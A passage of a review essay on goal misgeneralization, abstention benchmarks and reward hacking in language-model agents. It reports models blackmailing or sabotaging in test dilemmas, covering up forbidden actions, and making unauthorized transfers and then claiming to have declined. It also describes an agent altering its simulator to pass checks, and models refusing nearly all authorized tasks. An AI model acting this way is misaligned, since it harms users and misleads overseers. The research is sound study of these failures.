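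### Whether trained values carry over

Developers of current language models mostly rely on training to extend values to new cases. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) that no document can anticipate every value that might come up in conversation, so it tries to cultivate judgment that its Claude models can apply in context.

The most detailed evidence on whether this works comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested models in three fictional dilemmas where an AI could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, across the dilemmas.

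| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same with reasons, more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data was much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Training on it still worked as well as training on the larger set of dilemmas that resembled the test, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. The quality of the reasoning mattered more than the subject. In the final step of data preparation, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

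Kutasov and colleagues also used an automated audit covering a wider range of misconduct. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test did not reduce misconduct on this audit, and the model trained on advice had the best overall score. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

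A low score on such tests can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar dilemmas, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on research into models' internal workings, adds that Sonnet 4.5 recognized that it was being tested. The models in most of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so they could not have read about it. They might still have noticed that a scenario looked staged.

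*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives further evidence that improvements can carry over. In the study, AI agents developed training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic notes that the study did not check whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

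Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Anthropic had used Kutasov and colleagues' techniques on every production model since Opus 4.5, yet Lindsey lists recent misconduct by Claude and other systems, including cyberattacks on real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on the state of alignment research, calls the available means of controlling generalization "very crude".

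These findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training can fail to carry over, and that some kinds of training carry over further than others. They do not claim to know why those kinds work, or that their tests would reveal every failure. The designers already knew the right answers to their dilemmas, such as that Claude should not blackmail an engineer. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn to apply an intended reading in unfamiliar settings, which is easier than extending a concept that people have not settled.

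### When nothing favours one extension

The main objection to concept extrapolation is that the known cases may give no reason to prefer one extension over another, since all the candidate extensions fit those cases by definition. Lee and colleagues accept that this applies to their own method, writing that the training data alone gives "insufficient reason to prefer" any of the functions that fit it. An agent that picks one anyway is relying on something else, such as which features its network learns most easily.

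In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then gave them ordinary alignment training. The alignment training left open which values the models would adopt, so two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values depending on which specification the documents had described.

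This supports the objection, but it also suggests a reply. Designers usually know more about a goal than their labelled cases show, and they can give the agent that knowledge, including their reasons for wanting the goal. "Never blackmail an engineer" and "never coerce people" lead to the same action in a test about blackmailing an engineer, but only the second covers threatening a customer. A reason can rule out interpretations that an example leaves open, which may be part of why training on reasons carried over so well.

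The reasons behind a goal can also fail to settle how it applies in a new situation. Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences were strong but underdefined. When Yugoslavia broke up, someone with those loyalties had to decide which to keep, and the reasons behind each might not have been enough to choose between them. The reasons for caring about death in the 1960s were similarly inconclusive, because respect for a patient's life, the family's burden and the need for organs did not all favour the same definition of death.

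Armstrong accepts that there may be no clear choice at the second stage, and gives the concept of liberty as an example. This is partly why his work concentrates on generating the readings. He asks that an AI extend concepts at least as well as people do, which does not require it to find an answer where people have none. By that standard, an agent in 1960 could have been useful by describing the heart-based and brain-based readings of "dead" and identifying the patients for whom they conflicted. But someone would still have had to choose between the readings, so in the hardest cases an agent that uses concept extrapolation still has to ask or adopt a cautious compromise.

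Asking for clarification may be difficult for a more capable agent. An image classifier can show a person the pictures on which its interpretations of its goal disagree, but a planning agent's concepts may be so complicated that nobody knows how to display the conflict. Designers could have the agent work out how to put the question, but it would need to want to know what people really mean. The safeguard would then depend on the agent already having the right motivation, even though it is most useful when that motivation is missing.

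## Whether an agent can tell that its goal no longer applies

An agent needs a signal to know when to abstain or ask. Under Chow's rule, it abstains when its confidence is low. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks when its state is far from those it has already asked about, and concept extrapolation looks for cases where different readings of the goal conflict. Only the last of these signals concerns the goal directly. The other two measure how unsure the agent is or how unusual its situation looks, and a goal can stop applying without changing either.

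### Unfamiliar inputs and broken goals

Suppose the mouse that searches mazes for cheese was trained only in grey mazes with the cheese in the top-left corner. In a purple maze with the cheese in that corner, nearly every pixel is new, but "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" still require the same route. In a grey maze with the cheese two squares from the corner, only a few pixels are different, but the two goals conflict. A detector of unusual images would probably flag the purple maze and miss the grey one.

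Different readings of a goal agree on familiar cases, so any case where they conflict must differ from the familiar ones in some way. A detector that flagged every difference would therefore catch every conflict, but it would also flag almost every other case, because no two mazes or patients are exactly alike. A useful detector has to learn which differences to ignore.

### Limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

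Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general, without restrictions on the inputs. In their setup, the learner trains only on familiar inputs and is then tested on a mixture of familiar inputs and inputs of some new kind. It succeeds if its error rate approaches the lowest possible rate as training examples accumulate, whatever the new kind is. They extended this work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

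One obstacle is overlap, where the same input can come from either a familiar case or a new one. Suppose a monitor reading makes up 1% of familiar cases, and half of all test cases are new. The detector should flag that reading as new if it makes up 50% of the new cases, but not if it makes up 0.01% of them. The training data are identical in both situations, so the correct rule cannot be learned from them.

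Detection can be impossible even when familiar and new inputs do not overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that this can be true even with no fixed limit on the number of training examples, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. If each input is a number, for example, the training examples leave gaps, and new inputs might fall into any gap, however narrow. A detector that accepts inputs in the gaps may miss the new ones, while one that rejects them will also reject familiar inputs that were not among the training examples.

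Detection is learnable if inputs of a new kind always lie more than some known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. The detector accepts any input within $\tau$ of a training example and flags the rest. With $\tau = 0.1$ and training examples at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, it accepts 0.38 and flags 0.75. It never accepts an input of a new kind, and its false alarms become rarer as more examples fill the gaps. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable without a minimum distance if familiar and new inputs do not overlap and the density of one of the two groups does not change too abruptly.

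Fang and colleagues also identify conditions that favour detection, such as new images that clearly differ from the training images in both content and style. They conclude that designers should not expect one detector to work everywhere. The grey maze is an unfavourable case because an image with the cheese slightly out of place is very close to the training images. A better measure of distance would help, as it would for Plaut and colleagues' agent, but only a designer who already knew that the cheese matters could choose it.

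### Asking for help in CoinRun

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested several triggers for asking for help on a conflict of this kind. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. A second agent, trained on levels with the coin in other places, was the mentor. At each step, the first agent either acted alone or asked the mentor for an action. The researchers ran each trigger on 1,000 levels and compared triggers that produced the same number of requests.

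Five triggers measured the agent's uncertainty about its next action, for example by the probability of its most likely action. All five did better than never asking, by about the same amount. But the agent asked mostly when it reached the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin. Going right had always worked in training, so the agent had no reason to hesitate until it reached the wall and the level didn't end as usual.

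Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector trained on familiar observations. With raw images, it did barely better than the uncertainty signals, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. It did better with the agent's internal representation of the image. But asking the mentor for help at random times worked about as well as this, and clearly better than asking when the agent was uncertain. Random requests came throughout the level, so the mentor could steer the agent before it made a mistake.

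To find out how good a trigger could be, the researchers trained two more on the test levels themselves, which designers usually cannot do. Both beat every other trigger. With the trigger that used the images, the agent asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the trigger that used only the agent's internal representation, the agent asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. This second trigger had learned to request help near ledges, where the coin often was.

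Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal representation did not include the coin. In training, the agent could earn its reward by going right and ignoring the coin. A trigger that relied on this representation could not have detected the conflict between "get the coin" and "go right", because the agent did not represent the coin.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

A language model usually has some concept of whatever its user mentions, so it might be better at recognizing when to stop. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments, such as email, file storage and travel booking. One task in each pair is ready to carry out, and the other has one change that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask. For example, one task asks for a nonstop flight with "at most 0 stops", and its twin asks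 for a nonstop flight with "at least 1 stop".

An agent passes a pair only if it acts on the first task and abstains on the second, so an agent that always acts or always abstains scores 0%. An agent that ignores the content and abstains at random with probability $p$ passes a pair with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%.

For tasks that require the agent to change something, for example by sending an email, a program checks whether the agent took the critical action, and a language model judges whether its final message declined the request. The two checks have to agree. For tasks that only require the agent to provide information, only the language model's judgment is used.

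Liu and colleagues tested 17 models available in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%.

| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

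Flawed tasks probably explain little of the shortfall, since three annotators each rated between 94% and 98% of 100 sampled pairs as well designed. But Liu and colleagues have no human scores for comparison, and each model's score could be off by about 5.5 points in either direction.

They conclude that the ability to abstain is largely independent of the ability to solve tasks. Within a model, success on one task of a pair correlated slightly negatively with success on the other, averaging −0.10. Newer Claude models abstained correctly 13 points more often than their predecessors, and newer Gemini models 22 points more often. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models were better at acting but worse at abstaining.

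This is weaker evidence about general ability than it seems. The score for acting shows whether an agent went ahead with the required actions, not how well it did the whole task, so an agent can raise it just by being more willing to act. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test, giving 20 language models questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 with no definite answer. Llama 3.1 was almost no better at declining to answer these with 405 billion parameters than with 8 billion.

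*Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026), a concurrent study, also tested agents on impossible tasks. According to Liu and colleagues, it adapted existing tests of online shopping, command-line work and question answering, and measured whether agents stopped and how quickly. AgentAbstain does not report how many steps an agent takes after the first sign of a problem, but it covers more kinds of problems and tests whether the agent acts when nothing is wrong.

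### Which triggers involve a broken goal

AgentAbstain has eight types of trigger. For each type, the table gives the average share of pairs that the 17 models passed, calculated from their individual scores. The last column classifies the triggers using the terms introduced earlier for goals.

| Trigger | Example | Pairs passed | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | A request for a Slack message when the agent has only email tools | 67% | Tools |
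| Failed tool | An essential step that always returns an error | 56% | Tools |
| Risk found midway | "Clean up my temp folder", which holds files marked "do not delete" | 55% | Goal: decoupled proxy |
| Missing detail | A request to send "the patient's record" without naming the patient | 51% | Facts |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe | 39% | Goal: ambiguous |
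| High stakes | A request to post the user's salary details to a company channel | 36% | Goal: possibly a decoupled proxy |
| Conflicting constraints | A nonstop flight with at least one stop | 33% | Goal: impossible to satisfy |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says a meeting is at 2 pm and the calendar says 3 pm | 28% | Facts |

The temp folder is a clear case of a decoupled proxy, because being in that folder is usually a good sign that a file is disposable, but not for the marked files. Posting salary details is a less clear case, because the user may want them posted. Conflicting constraints leave no acceptable option, but every concept in the request still applies, so the goal is not undefined in the sense used here. None of the eight triggers produces an undefined goal.

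On this classification, the models' average pass rate was 61% for problems with tools, 41% for problems with the goal and 39% for problems with facts. They were better at noticing that they lacked the means to do a task than at noticing a faulty goal or faulty facts. The exact averages depend on how one classifies borderline triggers such as high stakes.

Even the goal problems are simpler than the one doctors faced with the first brain-dead patients on ventilators. "Clean up my Gmail" is a common kind of request, and the user could explain it in one sentence. The instruction, the tools or the data also always contain a sign of trouble. An agent that notices every "do not delete" label might still miss a concept that has split in two without such a sign, and an agent that misses the labels probably will.

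Most of the questions in AbstentionBench also lack facts needed to answer them. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Questions with an unclear intent or a subjective answer are more like ambiguous goals.

### Noticing a problem without stopping

An agent may fail to stop because it missed the problem or because it recognized the problem and carried on. For Liu and colleagues' triggers that appear only after work has begun, 74% of failures came after a tool had given the agent the information that revealed the problem. Some agents had clearly registered this information. GPT-5.4 read out a label saying that material was confidential and embargoed, then produced the material anyway. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing, then made unauthorized $500 transfers.

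Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained to reason at length before answering. Two such models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They did worse even on mathematics and science questions that lacked essential information, and sometimes invented what was missing. They expressed more doubt in their written reasoning than in their final answers. Longer reasoning generally made the models more accurate on answerable questions but no better at abstaining, and sometimes worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards definite answers too strongly. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models.

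*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, even when their answers fail to identify an unsolvable one. This is more hopeful than the CoinRun result, where the agent did not represent the coin. Designers may be able to build a trigger from information a language model already has, at least for unsolvable problems.

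An agent can also recognize too late that its goal no longer applies. Seven of the models that Liu and colleagues tested cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Across all the tasks on which agents should have abstained, 2.6% of runs ended with the agent taking the action, or giving the answer, and then claiming to have declined. On tasks that involved changing something, the rate was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money.

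The agents also weren't more careful when their actions had lasting effects. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that involved changing something and 61.8% of those that only asked for information.

### Checks outside the agent

A separate program can also decide when the agent must pause, so the agent doesn't have to notice the problem itself. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) built a check that intercepts each action before it takes effect. It verifies that the request includes every required detail and tries up to five times to confirm the current state of the system. For binding actions, a second language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user has explicitly approved the action.

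They tested seven models on 120 scenarios where the agent should pause and 24 where the user had supplied everything needed. Each model worked under three conditions: without guidance, with written instructions about when to pause, and with the external check.

| Model | Method | Paused when it should | Authorized tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No guidance | 53.3% | 19 of 24 |
| | Written instructions | 83.3% | 1 of 24 |
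| | External check | 90.0% | 22 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No guidance | 61.7% | 7 of 24 |
| | Written instructions | 75.8% | 2 of 24 |
| | External check | 90.0% | 19 of 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No guidance | 50.8% | 22 of 24 |
| | Written instructions | 63.3% | 20 of 24 |
| | External check | 87.5% | 18 of 24 |

With written instructions, GPT-4o and the Claude models declined nearly all the tasks the user had already authorized, but GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models improved on both measures. The external check produced the most correct pauses for all seven models. With only 24 authorized tasks, differences of one or two tasks between methods mean little.

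The check works because designers have listed in advance which details and approvals each action needs. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian acknowledge that this becomes difficult for an agent with hundreds of tools. The list also reflects what designers knew when they wrote it. If a hospital required approval before an agent switched off any ventilator, the check would stop the agent even if the agent had noticed nothing unusual about the patient. But if the hospital required approval only for removing ventilators from living patients, the check would depend on the same concept of death that no longer clearly applied.

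## How much optimization a faulty proxy can bear

Unlike asking or abstaining, a limit on optimization pressure doesn't depend on anything detecting a problem with the goal. The quantilizer's guarantee shows how such a limit can work when designers know roughly how much hidden harm people's ordinary actions cause. Designers usually know less than that, so they need to find out whether any level of pressure is both safe and useful, and whether they can identify it without knowing the true goal.

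### The rise and fall of true reward

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a language model has three possible responses to a prompt. The proxy score mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature that response C has a lot of.

| Response | Probability under the base model | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
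| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy looks good on the base model's responses, where its correlation with true quality is 0.88. But its favourite response is the worst one. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which returns the top-scoring of $n$ responses, gives these averages:

| Responses drawn | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.587 | 0.808 |
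| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

At first, selection mostly replaces B with A. Once B is nearly gone, selection mostly replaces A with C. True quality peaks at four draws, but the proxy score rises throughout, so it can't be used to find that peak.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in language models in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. To measure optimization pressure, they used the *KL divergence* between the optimized policy $\pi$ and the base model $\pi_0$:

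$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. For best-of-$n$, it is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, which is 0.19 for two draws and 3.6 for a hundred. Gold reward first rose in proportion to the square root of the divergence, then fell.

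*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) extends the explanation to training with AI judges and automatic checks. Any such evaluator reduces a complex objective to a simple score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may score the same. Strong optimization then favours whichever is easier to produce.

Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an imperfect proxy does not always produce this curve. A proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant has the wrong values but ranks every response correctly, so more selection never hurts. In other cases the proxy score rises and nothing else changes. Wahi describes a production system where a revised prompt raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the AI judge's preferred vocabulary. The system identified defects no more precisely than before.

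### Finding the peak with some true scores

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues analyse best-of-$n$ in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They replace each proxy score with its rank $u$ among the base model's responses, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If $r(u)$ is the true reward at rank $u$, the expected true reward after best-of-$n$ is

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

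Raising $n$ moves probability from lower-ranked responses to higher-ranked ones. At $n = 10$, responses ranked above about 0.905 gain probability and those below it lose probability. Raising $n$ helps as long as the responses gaining probability are better on average than those losing it.

Their theorem, that $f$ has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, is too broad. If $r(u) = u - 1.776u^2 + 0.924u^3$, expected true reward rises from 0.139 at one draw to 0.148 at two, falls to 0.140 at ten, then climbs again. The conclusion does hold if true reward has a single peak in proxy rank, as in the example with three responses, where the proxy ranks them B, A, C and their qualities are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. Under this condition, more selection may help throughout, hurt throughout, or help up to one point and hurt after it. Khalaf and colleagues also describe a fourth pattern, in which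 true reward falls first and then recovers.

Their tuning method, HedgeTune, finds the value of $n$ at which $f$ stops rising. It needs a one-time sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. The true scores could come from a stronger judge that is too expensive to use on every response.

HedgeTune can also tune a softer kind of selection, which picks among the $n$ draws at random but favours higher scores. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only among the responses it scored highest. Even when this affected the top 5%, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-$n$ once $n$ reached about 50. When a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting left the base model unchanged.

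The calibration holds only for cases like the ones in the sample. Suppose that, on a new kind of prompt, the base model gives response C 20% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B. A single draw then has an average quality of 0.68. Best-of-2 lowers the average to 0.67, and best-of-4, which worked best on familiar prompts, lowers it to 0.60.

### Goldilocks' Law

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider both unlimited and limited optimization pressure. Their agent knows its environment and pursues a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. In their example, the agent maintains software for an electricity grid and earns reward for avoiding outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code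 still passes. Designers could fix that flaw once they knew about it, but they could not list every such flaw in advance.

Marklund and colleagues call an agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between two baselines. The first is an agent that knows nothing about its environment or its goal, which is useless but mostly harmless. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network falls over and stays down. The second is a very capable agent with a random objective, which might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

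In the simplest version of their theorem, every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. Let $s$ be the share of outcomes that are safe, $a$ the chance that any particular outcome is attainable, and $v$ the average value that counts as safe performance. To reach $v$, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true goal:

$$\frac{1}{a}\left[v \log_2 \frac{v}{s} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-s}\right]$$

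The bracket reflects the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. The factor $1/a$ appears because the agent may be unable to reach its first choice, so the proxy has to rank many safe alternatives.

If one outcome in a million is safe, one in a billion is attainable, and $v$ is 0.5, the bracket is about 9 bits and the total is 9 billion bits, or roughly a gigabyte. That is a lot of feedback, but not an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues arrive at millions or billions of terabytes for their coding agent because they suppose that specifying a single outcome takes terabytes. But the bracket depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each one takes to describe, so their figure holds only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. This may be true if "outcomes" include every possible arrangement of the world, since nearly all of those are noise, but the theorem does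 not show it.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives the agent no information about a nearly identical one. This rules out general lessons such as "never disable a safety sensor". A second theorem assumes that the agent generalizes perfectly within groups of outcomes but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But if even one group were broad enough to be almost always attainable, such as "the grid runs much as it did last year", the factor $1/a$ would fall to about 1 and the bound would nearly disappear.

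Their result on limited pressure is more encouraging. The agent starts from a distribution $P_0$ over the best policies available to someone who knows nothing, then chooses the distribution $P$ that maximizes

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_P[\text{proxy}] - D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

where $\lambda$ is the optimization pressure. *Goldilocks' Law* says that, however little information designers can provide, there is some proxy and some positive $\lambda$ with which the agent does better than it would without any pressure. The only condition is that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others.

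As $\lambda$ rises from zero, expected true reward initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the proxy and the true reward under $P_0$. If that covariance is positive, a little optimization helps. This is true even of the unfamiliar prompt above, where C makes up 20% of responses. The correlation there is only 0.24 and best-of-2 already lowers average quality, but weaker optimization would still raise it from 0.68 to about 0.69.

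The law is an existence theorem, so it guarantees only that some proxy has a useful level of optimization, and that proxy may not be the one the designers have. It gives no method for finding $\lambda$. The covariance gives the direction of the first step but not the distance to the peak.

### Setting the level from the amount of feedback

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, provide the best current guide to choosing the level. They ask how much pressure a proxy can support if it was trained on $M$ comparisons, each recording which of two responses is better. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. If $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, no policy can improve on the base model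 by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second term in the minimum comes from counting the responses that appear in comparisons. The data give no information about any other response, so the agent can gain only by choosing among these. There are at most $2M$ of them, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the best of $N$ normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average.

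If $p$ is 1%, the limit is about $2.3\sigma$ with 600 comparisons and $4.2\sigma$ with 300,000, so 500 times the data does not quite double the possible gain. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting $K$ near $\log(pM)$. For 300,000 comparisons that is 8 nats, about the same as best-of-$n$ with 8,000 draws.

They tested the effect of the amount of training data using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used it to select among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. Peak gold reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the comparisons had no noise and about 95% when noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for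 this exact formula.

These experiments used gold reward to locate each peak. To set $K$ in advance, designers need to know $p$, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylized measure of how well preference data carry over between prompts. For a prompt unlike anything in the data, $p$ could be close to zero. The bound then allows almost no gain, so the right amount of optimization is close to zero too.

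Their proof also shows that a proxy can be imperfect without ever becoming harmful. The proxy in the proof equals the average true reward given the data, so expected true reward always equals expected proxy reward. Further optimization therefore eventually stops helping but never hurts. Real reward models, however, can systematically overrate some responses, and strong optimization selects for those responses.

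### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers often reduce a language model's reward during training in proportion to its KL divergence from the starting model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this discourages the model from drifting far to exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail if the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Suppose this chance is $1/t^3$ under the base model. One response in a billion then has an error above 1,000, and those errors average 1,500. A trained model could produce such responses 1% of the time, or still more extreme ones less often.

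| Size of error sought | Chance under base model | Chance after training | Rise in average proxy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 nats | 100,000 |
| Above 1 million | 1 in $10^{18}$ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 nats | 100 million |

Either change uses less KL divergence than picking the better of two responses. By going further into the tail, the model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed, such a small divergence barely changes average quality, so the gain in score is almost entirely error.

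Kwa and colleagues call this result "catastrophic Goodhart", meaning that the policy does no better than the base model, not necessarily that it causes a disaster. The same arithmetic also applies to disasters. A policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base model can raise the chance of a fatal action from one in a billion to one in a hundred. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could raise it to at most one in 10 million.

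If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit. The evidence on tails is reassuring so far. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models, and most of the samples looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for text that one of the models would score extremely highly. Producing the best text they found in 1% of responses would require over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. However, they could not search all possible text, and later reward models may behave differently.

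Even if a proxy's errors have light tails, stricter selection can stop finding better responses when the errors depend on quality. Suppose the proxy misjudges only middling responses. The highest scores will then come mostly from middling responses that it greatly overrates. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence of this kind explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true reward fall.

A designer can remove a heavy tail by capping the reward, but a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to ruin.

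### Penalties that respond to rare outcomes

The last column of the table suggests another remedy. *Chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio of new to old probabilities without taking its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)} - 1$$

It therefore grows as the model moves to rarer errors, whereas KL divergence shrinks. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan use it in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) to prove a guarantee for any proxy whose correlation with the true reward under the base policy is $r$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under that policy, true reward improves whenever

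$$\text{gain in proxy reward} > \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* explains that the penalty grows as the correlation between the proxy and the true reward weakens. The policy with the best guarantee is the one whose proxy reward exceeds the penalty by the most.

In the original example with three responses, $r$ is 0.88 and $\sigma$ is 0.07. The policy with the best guarantee gives A about 95% of the time, C about 5% and B never. The theorem guarantees an average quality of at least 0.83, and the policy achieves 0.875. Best-of-$n$ reaches at most 0.844, because it cannot eliminate B without also drawing C more often. Even a KL penalty tuned with the true scores reaches only 0.862.

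So knowing the proxy's correlation with the true goal can be enough to decide how hard to optimize. But designers have to estimate that correlation, and overestimating it lowers quality. If they believed it was 0.99, the policy would give C 8% of the time and average quality would be 0.861. If they believed it was 0.999, the policy would give C 29% of the time and average quality would drop to 0.754, barely above the base model's 0.743. A correlation measured on familiar prompts can also be wrong for new ones, as when it fell from 0.88 to 0.24 because C became more common.

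For agents that act over time, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to how often the agent visits each state, not just to its choice of action in each state. Kosoy's version of quantilizing does the same. In every environment they tested, penalizing state visits led to higher true reward than penalizing actions. The chi-squared version often did better than the KL version and was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty.

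Huang, Block and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about language models in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). They show that best-of-$n$ is not always the best way to use a given proxy and base model, and propose a pessimistic alternative that is optimal in their setting. Their method uses rejection sampling, which draws responses from the base model and accepts each one with a probability that depends on its score. Khalaf and colleagues note that remedies of this kind need extra computation to generate more responses or to estimate quantities such as the divergence.

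### When the base model cannot rule anything out

All these penalties assume that the base model gives bad actions little probability. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this assumption is least likely to hold in new situations. Designers want the agent to act like people they trust, but the penalty keeps it close to a model's predictions of what those people would do. When a situation is unlike the model's training data, its predictions are uncertain, so it has to give some probability to many actions those people would never take.

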